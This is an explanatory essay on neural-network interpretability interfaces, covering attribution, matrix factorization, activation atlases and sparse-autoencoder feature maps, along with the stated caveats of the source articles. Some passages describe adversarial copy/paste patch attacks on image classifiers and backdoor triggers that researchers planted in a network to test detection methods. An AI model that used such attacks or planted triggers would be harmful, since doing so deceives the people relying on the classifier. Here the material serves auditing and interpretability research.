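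The article's spatial interface shows attribution for positions in the hidden layers instead of for pixels. A reader can then find out whether the floppy ear at some position mattered, which is more useful than knowing whether the colour of one pixel did. The program calculates each position's attribution to all 1,000 classes. That is too many numbers to take in, so it reduces them to a few that it can draw over the activation grid. Hovering over a cell shows the classes that the position supports most. On the puppy's ear these might be breeds of dog with floppy ears, and moving the pointer to the kitten shows how the list changes.

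Hovering also highlights related positions in the other hidden layers. This layer-to-layer attribution uses the same formula, with the activation of a later unit j in place of the logit:

attribution(i, j) = a(i) · ∂a(j) / ∂a(i)

The article argues that attribution is more reliable between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear. Following a chain of such steps from edges up to an ear is riskier, because a reader who takes only the strongest link each time ignores the weaker ones, and a hundred weak links can add up to more than the strong one.

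Spatial attribution adds up the contributions of all the channels at a position. In the example, the puppy's ear has an attribution of 1, the sum of 2 from the floppy ear detector and −1 from the fur detector. A position with a single detector contributing 1 would look the same. If two detectors contributed 5 and −5, the position would seem not to matter.

The channel interface sums each detector's attributions over all positions and shows the detectors that contributed most to the final classification, each with its picture. Hovering over the floppy-ear detector displays a heatmap of where it was active and a list of the classes it supports. Clicking on it shows the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later channels it supports most. The sum doesn't show where each detector contributed, and positive and negative contributions can cancel. If a fur detector contributes 2 on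 the puppy and −2 on the kitten, its total is zero, so it drops off the list even though it affected the answer in both places.

The heatmap is easy to misread because it shows the channel's activation, while the interface selects the channel by its attribution. A detector can be just as active on the kitten as on the puppy even if nearly all of its attribution comes from the puppy. A reader who assumes that the bright areas are the source of the evidence for "Labrador retriever" is confusing activation with attribution, which the article keeps separate.

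A careful reader can still use the heatmap for a simple check. Before hovering over a detector that looks like a floppy ear, the reader can guess where it should be active. If the heatmap highlighted the grass, the guess or the label would be wrong. Highlighting on the puppy's ears would be weaker evidence that the label is right, because a detector for brown fur or the edges of heads might also be active there in this photograph.

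The opening figure combines these elements for two classes, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". It shows mixed4d channels next to the photograph with their net evidence for each class, and readers can hover to see where each channel was active. Comparing the two classes shows what separates them, as with the hartebeest and the impala.

### Fewer pieces with matrix factorization

Looking at every neuron separately would avoid these losses, but nobody can inspect 100,000 neurons for each photograph. Even for channels, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that it would take hours to understand all those with a slight effect on the output. Because many channels are active together and many others hardly respond, the article uses a small number of groups, each combining some positions with some channels.

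To do this, the program flattens the cube into a table with one row for each position and one column for each channel. A tiny invented version for the photograph might look like this:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of the puppy's ear | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Base of the puppy's ear | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Where the animals touch | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The kitten's face | 0 | 2 | 4 |

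Two groups are enough to reproduce every number. The first combines the channels in the proportions (3, 1, 0), and the second in the proportions (0, 1, 2). We can call them "puppy" and "kitten". The rows contain these amounts of each:

| Position | Puppy | Kitten |
|---|---|---|
| Tip of the puppy's ear | 2 | 0 |
| Base of the puppy's ear | 1 | 0 |
| Where the animals touch | 1 | 1 |
| The kitten's face | 0 | 2 |

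For instance, the third row is 1 × (3, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2) = (3, 2, 2). In matrix form, the program looks for

A ≈ W · H

where A is the table of activations, W has the amount of each group at each position, and H has the proportions of the channels in each group. It chooses W and H to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. A real layer doesn't split up exactly, so some error remains.

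The interface can draw two things for each group. The group's column in W is a map of where it occurs, which the program can colour in over the photograph. Its row in H is a direction in activation space, which feature visualization can turn into a picture. For a table of twelve numbers, this doesn't reduce the count, since W and H together have fourteen. For 196 positions and 512 channels, six groups need 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers instead of 100,352, and the reader has to look at only six pictures.

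The method is non-negative matrix factorization, which requires every number in W and H to be zero or more. Without that rule, the program could reproduce the example just as well with the groups (3, 2, 2) and (3, 0, −2). The tip of the ear is their sum, and the kitten's face is the first minus the second. But the second group means something like "floppy ear without whiskers", and the kitten contains a negative amount of it. Amounts that can only add up are easier to understand as parts of a picture. They also suit activations after ReLU, which are never negative. The article notes that the rule makes the summary less efficient, but that in the authors' experience the groups seem more independent and meaningful. It doesn't report a measurement of this.

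The groups apply to only one photograph, because the program derived them from that photograph's activations. Suppose another picture shows a long-haired spaniel, and the floppy-ear and fur channels are equally active. The best group might be (3, 3, 0), and the puppy's (3, 1, 0) would leave a large error. Neither group would help with a photograph of a ship. The sparse autoencoders described earlier don't have this limit, because they learn one set of directions from many images.

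A designer also has to decide what to factorize. Factorizing the activations, as the article does, gives groups that describe what the network detected. Factorizing the gradients would emphasize what could change the network's behaviour, and factorizing the attributions would emphasize what caused its current output. For example, if the floppy-ear and long-fur channels are always active together, factorizing the activations will put them in one group and hide that the ear supports the Labrador label while the fur counts against it.

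Once the program has the groups, it can calculate an attribution for each. When the article's code divided mixed4d into six groups for the photograph of the puppy and kitten, it produced these values, with the groups in order from left to right across the image:

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
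| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

Nearly all the support for the Labrador comes from the first two groups. Group 4 raises both logits by almost the same amount, so it hardly affects the choice between them. Group 3 lowers both, but lowers the tiger cat's more, so it slightly favours the Labrador. A reader who looked only at the Labrador column would count group 3 as evidence against the Labrador. These attributions are subject to the weaknesses of activation times gradient, since several nonlinear blocks lie between mixed4d and the logits.

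The article also tries to make the groups in different layers fit together, so that a reader can follow how earlier groups combine into later ones. For each neuron, the program calculates the attribution to every group in the later layer and splits the neuron's activation in proportion to the absolute values. For example, an activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two later groups is split into 4 and 2. The program then factorizes the enlarged table and merges the split entries. Because it uses absolute values, this method can group a neuron with a later feature that the neuron suppresses. The article says the method may not be the best one.

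### A grammar for designers

The article introduces so many combinations that it offers what it calls a grammar for describing them. An interface consists of elements, each of which displays some content, such as activations or attributions, in some style, such as optimized images or an ordinary chart. The content belongs to a substrate, which is a layer of the network divided into atoms. The designer chooses whether these atoms are neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations change what the reader sees, for instance by filtering the atoms or projecting the content onto another substrate.

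The interfaces for the Labrador photograph fit into the scheme as follows:

| Interface | Atoms | Content | Presentation | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Neurons at one position | Activations | Optimized images | Sort by activation |
| Activation grid | Positions | Activations | One optimized image per position | Scale by strength |
| Spatial attribution | Positions | Attributions | Overlay on the grid | Hover for classes and other layers |
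| Channel attribution | Channels | Attributions | Optimized images, heatmap on hover | Filter by attribution, click for other layers |
| Neuron groups | Groups of positions and channels | Activations | Optimized images and coloured maps | Factorize |

A designer would mainly use such a table to find combinations that nobody has built. The article gives an example based on a method by Koh and Liang, which estimates how much each training image influenced an output. With training images as another substrate, a designer can connect them to hidden layers as well. An interface could then show which training images did most to make the floppy-ear detectors respond to the puppy, or to make those detectors count towards "Labrador retriever". Adding the network's weights as a substrate leads to interfaces for changing a network as well as inspecting it. A designer can't tell from the grammar which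 combinations are worth building, or whether the information they show is accurate.

The grammar probably helps beginners much less. It is more abstract than anything before it, and it organizes interfaces that a newcomer has only just met. In *Summary of Paper*, a set of student slides from the University of Virginia, Fang defines "semantic", "canonical" and "reify" before getting to neural networks, and then explains semantic dictionaries, both kinds of attribution and matrix factorization. The grammar gets a single slide, titled "How to make combinations of techniques", with almost no explanation. One student's slides can't show what most readers learn, but they fit the impression that readers learn more from the examples than from the grammar.

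A beginner can still use the grammar as a checklist for reading a figure, asking which layer it comes from, how the designer divided that layer, and whether it shows activations or attributions. The table lists "attributions" for the channel interface, but the heatmap that appears on hovering shows activations, so checking the last item would prevent the misreading described above.

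## Mapping a million activations in an atlas

The groups that matrix factorization finds describe only one photograph, whereas an activation atlas covers a whole layer. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* builds on a 2014 picture by Andrej Karpathy in which photographs with similar activations are close together. Viewers can see which photographs the network represents similarly, but they have to guess why. Carter and colleagues kept the arrangement and replaced the photographs with optimized images.

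An activation atlas shows combinations of neurons that occur when the network processes real photographs. Drawing every neuron separately would in theory also give an overview, but according to Activation Atlas, the network rarely uses a neuron by itself. The article compares neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet, from which a learner would find out much less about English than from its common words.

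### From photographs to a map

The program makes an atlas of one layer in these steps:

1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network.
2. Keep one activation vector from each image, taken at a random position away from the edges.
3. Use UMAP to place the million vectors on a plane, with similar vectors close together.
4. Lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
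5. Optimize an image for each average.
6. Label each cell with the class it supports most, according to the average attribution of its vectors.

The program can also scale each cell by how many vectors fall into it. A middle layer has 14 by 14 positions, so the sample contains at most one in 196 of the vectors the photographs produced in that layer. Randomly chosen positions fall on backgrounds as well as objects, which is probably why sand, water and floors take up so much of the map.

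UMAP mainly preserves close neighbours, so adjacent cells usually contain similar activations, but the distance between regions far apart on the map is a much weaker guide to how similar they are.

Each cell is labelled with the class whose logit its activation vectors raise most on average. Suppose a cell contains two vectors. The first adds 1 to the logit for "sandbar" and 2 to the logit for "starfish", and the second adds 3 to "sandbar" and subtracts 2 from "starfish". The averages are 2 and 0, so the label is "sandbar", even though the first vector raises "starfish" more. In mixed5b, the logits depend linearly on the activations, so the average attribution equals the attribution of the average vector. In earlier layers, a vector's effect depends on the rest of its photograph, so the label reflects an average over those contexts. Near the start of the network, the averages are so small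 that the top classes are fairly arbitrary.

### Why the angle matters

Each cell has an average vector v, and the program looks for an image whose activation vector h resembles it. The usual objective for a direction is the dot product h · v. The atlas uses

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

which is the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v.

If v = (1, 0) and n = 1, an image with h = (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so it scores 1.8. An image with h = (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1, so it scores 2. The new objective therefore ranks the second image higher, even though its dot product is smaller. Raising n to 2 widens the gap, with scores of 1.08 and 2.

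The second image represents the cell better. The first activates neuron 2 more strongly than neuron 1, although the cell's average contains no activity from neuron 2. This doesn't affect the dot product because v has a zero in that position. Neighbouring cells also tend to differ only slightly in direction, so without the cosine several of them could get nearly the same strongly activating image.

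Odd values of n can cause errors in code that implements the formula. With n = 1, the vector (−2, 0) also scores 2, because squaring removes the minus sign. This can't happen with raw activations, since none are negative after ReLU, but it can after whitening, which the article also recommends.

Activation Atlas applies whitening to activation space, as the 2017 article did to image coordinates. If neuron 1 usually varies ten times as much as neuron 2, an average of (10, 1) points almost entirely along neuron 1, so the picture will mostly show what activates that neuron. Dividing each neuron's activation by its typical spread turns the average into (1, 1), so both neurons influence the picture. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the pictures, but write that they don't yet fully understand why.

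### What an average can hide

Suppose a cell contains the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), where neuron 1 detects dog fur and neuron 2 detects car windows. Their average is (0.5, 0.5). If fur and car windows never appear at the same position, no image has produced that direction. But the program will draw a picture for it anyway, perhaps a window covered in fur, and a viewer could mistake this picture for a concept the network has learned.

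UMAP reduces the risk by putting similar vectors in the same cell. The average of (1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2) is (0.95, 0.15), which is close to both. We expect the most trouble where two regions of the map meet. Averaging can also hide rare activations. For example, 99 copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1) average to (0.99, 0.01). A cell's size shows how many vectors went into it but not how much they differed, so readers have to check the individual activations to tell whether the group is tight or mixed.

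### The guided tour

The article opens with a finished atlas, which few newcomers could understand, before going back to a single photograph and the grid of optimized images from the 2018 article. It then introduces the million images with a figure that shows the photographs, the cloud of points and the grid side by side.

Carter and colleagues admit that the atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, can be overwhelming, so they lead the reader round it, starting at the top left with animal heads. These look more like a collection of eyes, fur and noses than particular species. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear further down, followed by legs and feet on different kinds of ground, and then ground without animals. Sand and rock blend into beaches and open water. The other side of the map has patterns that resemble text, which are useful for classes such as "menu"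 and "book jacket". People appear above these patterns, and round fruit, sorted mostly by colour, appears on the way back to the left.

The tour shows readers how to use the pictures and labels together. In the water region, the labels include "starfish" and "sea lion", but the pictures contain no animals. The network apparently uses water as evidence for animals that live in it. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the labels in the region showing people name what they use, wear or do, such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". The people in these pictures also have uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

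Labels for lakes and oceans are mixed together, and the article concludes that the layer doesn't really distinguish between them. The map alone is weak evidence for this, because two groups that are separate in 512 dimensions can overlap in two. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell lakes from oceans using the activations.

The article also traces curved paths across the map, along which the number of fruits increases, a lone person becomes a crowd, or water turns into beach and then cliffs. Along another path, plants become blurrier. Carter and colleagues speculate that blur could help the network judge size, since the leaves behind small insects are often blurred in photographs. But they drew the paths on the finished map and don't know what the paths look like in the original space.

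After the tour, the article compares layers. The region for "cabbage" is vague in mixed3b, contains leaves that could belong to any plant in mixed4c, and has leaves curled into balls in mixed5b. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support "sandbar", but they appear in one picture in mixed5b. This may be partly because a position in mixed5b covers more of the photograph and so often includes both.

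Some comparisons between layers use the outline of the whole map. A vague area of mammals in mixed4a splits into animals and people in mixed4b, and into small "peninsulas" by mixed4c. These outlines are less reliable than the pictures because the layout differs between layers for reasons unrelated to the network.

### One class at a time

Activation Atlas studies the class "fireboat" by fading out every cell that doesn't support it. In the layer mixed4d, three clusters remain, showing windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". The map for "streetcar" also shows windows, but with buildings instead of water. Later layers can combine parts that many classes share, so the network doesn't need a separate fireboat detector in mixed4d.

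The authors say they cherry-picked these regions to keep the example short. They also supply a version that lets readers explore other classes and includes negative attributions, which the worked example leaves out.

A class activation atlas lays out only the activations relevant to one class. For these smaller sets, t-SNE generally worked better than UMAP, possibly because the data is sparser. The article offers two filters for relevance. Suppose a patch of blue water adds 0.5 to "snorkel" and less to every other class, while a fish adds 2 to "snorkel" and 3 to some kind of fish. Filtering by rank keeps only activations that support "snorkel" more than any other class, so it keeps the water and drops the fish. Filtering by magnitude keeps activations that add a lot to "snorkel", so it keeps the fish and may drop the water.

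Google's companion post, also called *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, has more examples. The atlas for "red fox" contains pointed ears, white snouts in red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds. The one for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably because artichokes bloom purple. These pictures make sense, but they are weak evidence because a reader who knows what a fox looks like will find one in them. An icon that doesn't seem to belong to its class is more informative.

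### A baseball on a grey whale

Carter and colleagues found such icons by comparing two similar classes. They plotted each activation from left to right by the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and used t-SNE to group similar activations vertically. In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", an icon on the scuba side shows something round, shiny and metallic, and its strongest attribution is to "steam locomotive". They guessed that the network uses the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. They added a picture resembling the icon to a photograph of a snorkeller to see how the scores would change.

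Activation Atlas compares "grey whale" with "great white shark", and one unexpected icon on the shark side looks like a baseball. The article suggests that one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

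In a third comparison, between "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared on the "wok" side. They were less effective at lowering the score for "frying pan", which was expected from the plot because the noodle icons were nearer the middle. This suggests that an icon's position is related to how much it matters, although one case can't establish that.

The article then tests ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image, this rose to about half. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that it wasn't working just by covering up the whale.

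Choosing the corner helps only a little. If each corner had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one would work in 87% of images (1 − 0.6⁴). Success must therefore depend mostly on the patch and the photograph, and much less on where the patch goes.

This is the best evidence in the article that people can learn something true from an atlas. The researchers predicted how the network would answer on images it hadn't seen, and the prediction could have failed. Someone who hadn't seen the icon would have no reason to try a baseball based on what they knew about whales or sharks. The three articles don't test most of their other pictures this way.

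The result is still limited. The article says that not every comparison reveals patches like these and that some icons have no effect. It doesn't count the failures, so we can't tell how often a reader's guess would be right. All the tests used one network. Adversarial patches, which a program optimizes to fool the network, are far more reliable. The article recommends a different approach for finding failures systematically.

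The test also doesn't confirm the explanation about stitching and teeth. A baseball could push the network towards "shark" because it is white and round, which noise is not. Pasting on a plain white ball, or a baseball with its stitching painted over, would help separate these possibilities.

### Searching for pasted objects automatically

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used optimized patches to choose real objects that might fool a classifier. They adjusted the inner activations of an image generator until its patches made a ResNet50, a newer ImageNet classifier, mistake bees for flies. The patches contained coloured balls, so the researchers tried a traffic light. Pasting one onto a photograph of a bee changed the network's classification from "bee", at 55% confidence, to "fly", at 97%.

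They report that for nearly every pair of classes they allowed themselves only ten attempts with real objects, which gives readers some idea of the failure rate. They also tested a baseline inspired by the atlas article, using Indian and African elephants as the classes, and found no evidence that it suggested useful objects. The two elephants share most of their features, so pictures of one mostly suit the other. One pair of classes is limited evidence, but we expect atlases to work poorly on such pairs too.

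A year later, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. For each pair of classes, their method, SNAFUE, does the following:

1. Generate 30 patches that turn the first class into the second, and keep the best ten.
2. Find the 300 natural images, out of 265,457, whose activations late in the network are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any that already look like the second class to the network.
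3. Paste each of the 300 onto 50 photographs at random positions, and keep the ten that work best.

They knew of nine successful pasted-object cases on ImageNet networks, three of them from the atlas article. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine pairs of classes, and in most cases the objects resembled the original ones. Since the search used a ResNet18, these results partly address the objection that the 2019 test covered only one network.

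They then ran the search on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. Of the 50,000 patches it returned, 6.9% worked on at least half the photographs. Patches of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and patches of young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. As a control more demanding than noise, they pasted on pieces of photographs of the second class, and 10.4% of these worked at least half the time. Even pieces of the second class often fail, and patches of other objects can come fairly close to their success rate.

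The method nearly always failed when the two classes were dissimilar. The researchers tried to get items of clothing classified as traffic-related objects, and only one patch in 1,000 worked on at least half the photographs. Pasted objects seem to change the classification mainly when the two classes are already close, like the whale and the shark.

In all these searches, nobody knows beforehand which mistakes exist. For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues therefore planted 12 faults in a ResNet50. For example, they retrained it to label images containing a fork "cicada". They showed visualizations from nine methods to 1,000 people, who had to choose the trigger, such as the fork, from eight options.

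No single method helped people choose correctly half the time, though all the methods should be compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The choice of coordinates made a large difference for pictures of class outputs, which were among the worst with the Fourier coordinates of the 2017 article and among the best when a small network generated the pixels. Pictures of neurons inside the network helped less than pictures of the class. The researchers suggest one reason is that the network usually recognizes a trigger through a pattern across several neurons. This supports the alphabet argument for atlases, although they didn't test an atlas.

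The network also had four secret faults, and finding their triggers was the challenge in Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Two of five teams identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The team using SNAFUE found only the spoon. Another team found three by optimizing images for each class with a diversity term, much as in *Feature Visualization* (2017). That team reported that when it maximized the logit, the class's stronger, ordinary features tended to hide a planted trigger. An atlas might avoid this because it also shows weaker responses, but its sample would have to include photographs with the trigger.

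A more recent method, *UNBOX* (2026), builds a list of words that describe what a classifier responds to, without using its activations or training data. It found that vision transformers often recognized the class "horizontal bar" by straight lines on unrelated objects.

### Maps of learned features in newer networks

Newer maps usually show the feature directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned, whereas the 2019 atlas showed averages of activations. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, and used UMAP to place its 32,000 features on an interactive map. To make the features more reproducible, they required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The direction (0.5, 0.5) from the fur and car windows would meet that requirement, so a feature may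 still be a direction that no image produced.

They coloured the map by how much each feature contributes to a task. Features for classifying images were spread widely, while those for judging depth or outlining objects were in smaller areas. UMAP preserves only local structure, so the researchers also compared the features' directions in the original space. There, the 100 most important features for each task were more alike than randomly chosen ones. A reader of the 2019 atlas could check its "peninsulas" in the same way.

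Some features on the map are easy to misread. Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere in a photograph except on the object they help to classify, so a reader could mistake the active area for the object. An earlier autoencoder for the same network, in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), had a feature for dogs' shadows and a cluster of related features for animals' ears, eyebrows and cheeks.

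Feature directions don't always form a useful map. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied UMAP to features from two models of gene activity in single cells, and got structureless clouds of points. The directions were almost all at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0007, so no feature had close neighbours. The study instead linked features that tend to be active together. This is less of a problem for the 2019 atlas, because two photographs of beaches can share many features and so have similar activation vectors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which maps the features of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, uses UMAP only for exploration.

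Atlases of two networks can't be compared directly, because each network has its own activation space. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by describing every neuron in the space of a third network, such as CLIP. Each neuron's position is the average of CLIP's outputs for about 30 image crops that strongly activate it. Neurons from different networks then have coordinates in the same space, and a user can search for them by typing a word.

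To compare two networks, the program finds the best match in the second for each neuron in the first, and averages the similarities. If a network had three neurons with best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score would be 0.6. The score can differ in the other direction, since the second network may contain many things that the first lacks. Averaging causes the same difficulty here as in the atlas. A neuron that responds to cats and cars would fall between the two in CLIP's space, where a search for either word might miss it.

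Transformers raise a further problem for maps built from single positions. In GoogLeNet, an activation depends on a limited area around its position, but in a transformer it can depend on the whole image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows that the part of an image where a feature is active is often not the part that causes the activation. One feature seemed to detect open mouths, but it also depended on eyes and a nose elsewhere in the picture. An atlas of a transformer could therefore group activations correctly and still lead readers to look at the wrong part of each photograph.

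Reading a map of 32,000 features takes far longer than exploring mixed4c. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the map with tables that rank features by their relation to a text classifier's predictions and errors, so users can start with the ones most likely to matter. Others use AI systems to do the reading. In 2022 Casper and his co-authors had ChatGPT summarize machine-written captions of their patches. It identified the cats and the children but found no common theme in a set of striped objects.

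In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents examine the features of a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. An agent sees the five X-rays that most activate a feature, with the active areas marked, and rates the feature from 0, for real evidence of a collapsed lung, to 10, for an irrelevant cue such as medical hardware. Carter and colleagues made the same kind of judgement when they saw a baseball among the sharks. They then pasted the baseball onto pictures of whales. The equivalent here would be to add the suspected cue to X-rays of healthy lungs and see whether the diagnosis changes.

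## The limits the articles state to their readers

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* warns in its introduction that an atlas shows only activations that occur in the photographs its makers sampled. By then the reader has seen a finished atlas full of buildings, food and animal ears. All three articles open with a polished figure, so readers see a persuasive picture before any caveat.

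The table lists the main caveats in *Feature Visualization* (2017), *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) and the Activation Atlas article (2019), roughly in the order they appear.

| Article | Caveat | Where it stands | When the reader meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A genuine example may show only one facet of a feature | Body | After the first optimized images, before the diverse ones |
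| 2017 | Neurons may not be the right units to study | Body | Right after the cats, foxes and cars |
| 2017 | The authors hand-picked the random directions on display | Caption | With the figure |
| 2017 | The authors have almost no clue how to choose meaningful directions | Body | After the figures that add and blend neurons |
| 2017 | Differences in settings make fair comparisons hard | Body | Beside the comparison |
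| 2017 | Visualization alone will never be enough | Conclusion | After every figure |
| 2018 | The interfaces are speculative | Introduction | After the opening figure, before the others |
| 2018 | GoogLeNet's neurons seem unusually meaningful | Introduction, with a footnote | After the opening figure, before the others |
| 2018 | No attribution method is clearly right | Body | After the opening figure, which uses attribution |
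| 2018 | The program smooths the gradient for spatial attribution | Footnote | Before the figure, if the reader opens the note |
| 2018 | A model trained through the interface may fool its users | Body, in parentheses | After all the interfaces |
| 2018 | Neurons may not keep one meaning, and attribution may be wrong | End section | After every figure |
| 2019 | An atlas depends on the sampled data | Introduction and end section | After the opening atlas, before the others |
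| 2019 | Labels in early layers can be chaotic | Body | During the tour |
| 2019 | The authors drew the paths on the flat map afterwards | Body | After the paths |
| 2019 | The authors cherry-picked the fireboat and streetcar regions | Body, in parentheses | Beside the figure |
| 2019 | The authors tested the pasted patches on only one network | Body | After the baseball |
| 2019 | Nobody can usefully compare atlases of two models | Conclusion | After every figure |
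| 2019 | An atlas hides how neurons combine, doesn't line up layers, and depends on settings | End section | After every figure |

The caveat about hand-picked directions is the best placed because it is in a caption, which anyone who looks at the figure will probably read. Only readers who finish the article will see the caveats in its closing sections. A lecturer who copies a figure into slides, as the open licence allows, can also easily leave those caveats out.

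### Why pictures of neurons aren't enough

*Feature Visualization* has no section on limitations. Its broadest caveat is in the conclusion, which predicts that the method alone will "never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and must be combined with other tools. An earlier passage gives a reason: blending two neurons shows how those two interact, but hundreds of directions interact at once in a real network. A block with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs of channels and more than 22 million triples. Even a complete gallery of pairs would omit most of the possible combinations, and it wouldn't show which ones affect the network's output.

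The conclusion of Feature Visualization lists three open problems: how neurons interact, which units are the most meaningful, and how to show all the facets of a feature. This list is useful to someone looking for a research project, but less so to a newcomer trying to decide how far to trust a particular picture.

Google's announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* and published the same day, makes a much stronger claim than the article does. It says the researchers can visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. The article has an appendix with a picture of every channel, but it also shows a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and suggests that neurons may be the wrong units. Researchers can have a picture of every channel without knowing what many of them detect. Readers who came from the announcement would have seen the stronger claim first.

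### Do neurons keep one meaning?

The introduction to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls the interfaces speculative and leaves doubts about them to a closing section, "How Trustworthy Are These Interfaces?", to avoid raising the doubts piecemeal. This keeps the demonstrations uncluttered, but readers use several interfaces before they learn what could make all of them wrong.

The closing section asks whether a neuron means roughly the same thing in different images, and whether its picture shows that meaning accurately. A semantic dictionary needs both to be true. The authors answer that many of GoogLeNet's neurons seem to correspond to meaningful ideas, and a footnote describes how they checked:

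- They made the pictures without a generator network, so that the content would be causally linked to the neuron's activation.
- They looked at real images that activate the neuron to different degrees.
- They used the diversity term to look for different inputs that activate it.

Leaving out the generator supports the picture's accuracy but gives little evidence that the neuron responds consistently to one thing. A neuron could respond to floppy ears at an activation of 10 and to carpets at 3, and the picture would show only ears. Looking at weaker activations is the right way to check for this, but the article doesn't report how many neurons passed or what counted as passing, so "many" is hard to interpret. The section also cites arithmetic on word embeddings, which is weaker support because it concerns directions, and directions can be meaningful in a network whose single neurons are not.

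For neurons that respond to both cats and cars, Building Blocks suggests that an interface could show several diverse images, or replace the neurons with directions that separate the ideas better. It acknowledges that adversarial examples can fool a feature detector just as they fool a whole network, but argues that a detector can be useful without being flawless and that its misfires can be interesting in themselves.

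How reassuring this is depends on the use. Suppose a floppy-ear detector has an activation above 5 at 90 of 100 positions that contain a floppy ear, and at 50 of 1,000 positions that don't. It detects 90% of the ears and errs at 5% of the other positions, but only 90 of the 140 positions with a high activation, or 64%, contain an ear. Readers of a semantic dictionary infer the ear from the high activation, so they would be wrong about one time in three. Someone studying how the network handles ears in general could accept that error rate, but it is a more serious problem for someone explaining a single classification.

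### Can readers trust the attributions?

Building Blocks acknowledges that recent work has found many attribution methods unreliable. It adds that the idea of attribution may itself be flawed, because the share of the output credited to each input can depend on the path taken from the baseline.

The article suggests that future interfaces could show how much an attribution depends on the path. An interface could display "0 to 6" for the first input of the product 2 × 3, and just "2" for the first input of the sum 2 + 3, which gets 2 on any path. A reader could then tell which attributions are safe to interpret.

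Building Blocks considers attribution between adjacent layers to be on firm ground because the mapping is "essentially" linear. This is its strongest defense of attribution, since a reader who knows the network's structure can examine it. But the blocks that the articles treat as layers contain several convolutions, some with a ReLU between them, so even the step from mixed4c to mixed4d isn't exactly linear.

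For layers further apart, the authors rely on experience. They found attribution among high-level features near the output much more consistent than attribution back to the input, and they believe that the path is not the dominant problem. They give no measurements, and a method can be consistent but wrong. For example, activation times gradient always credits each input of 2 × 3 with the full product, 6. The opening figure depends on this weaker justification, because it attributes "Labrador retriever" to channels in mixed4d, which is three blocks away from the logits.

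The section then offers a general standard that what an interface displays should not lead users to wrong conclusions about what it leaves out. The authors compare this to a principle Mackinlay formulated for data visualization, and they admit that their own interfaces could be better. For example, the heatmap in the channel interface is easy to mistake for a map of attribution. A designer could test for this mistake by asking readers to point to the evidence for "Labrador retriever" and comparing their answers with the attribution at each position.

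### A network with unusually clear neurons

The authors say they use GoogLeNet because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, so their examples may make neurons in other networks seem more meaningful than they are. Suppose 60% of the neurons in one network have clear pictures, compared with 20% in each of nine others. Someone who saw only the first network would expect 60%, but the average over all ten is 24%.

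Building Blocks distinguishes its interfaces from the network they are shown on. It says the basic ideas can be applied to networks in other domains, and it supplies code for trying other models. This is plausible, since a semantic dictionary needs only activations and pictures, which a program can produce for many networks. But the pictures from other networks might mean much less to a reader. According to a footnote, the authors were investigating why GoogLeNet's neurons were so clear, so in 2018 they couldn't tell readers which other networks would have similarly clear neurons.

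### Training a network to look right

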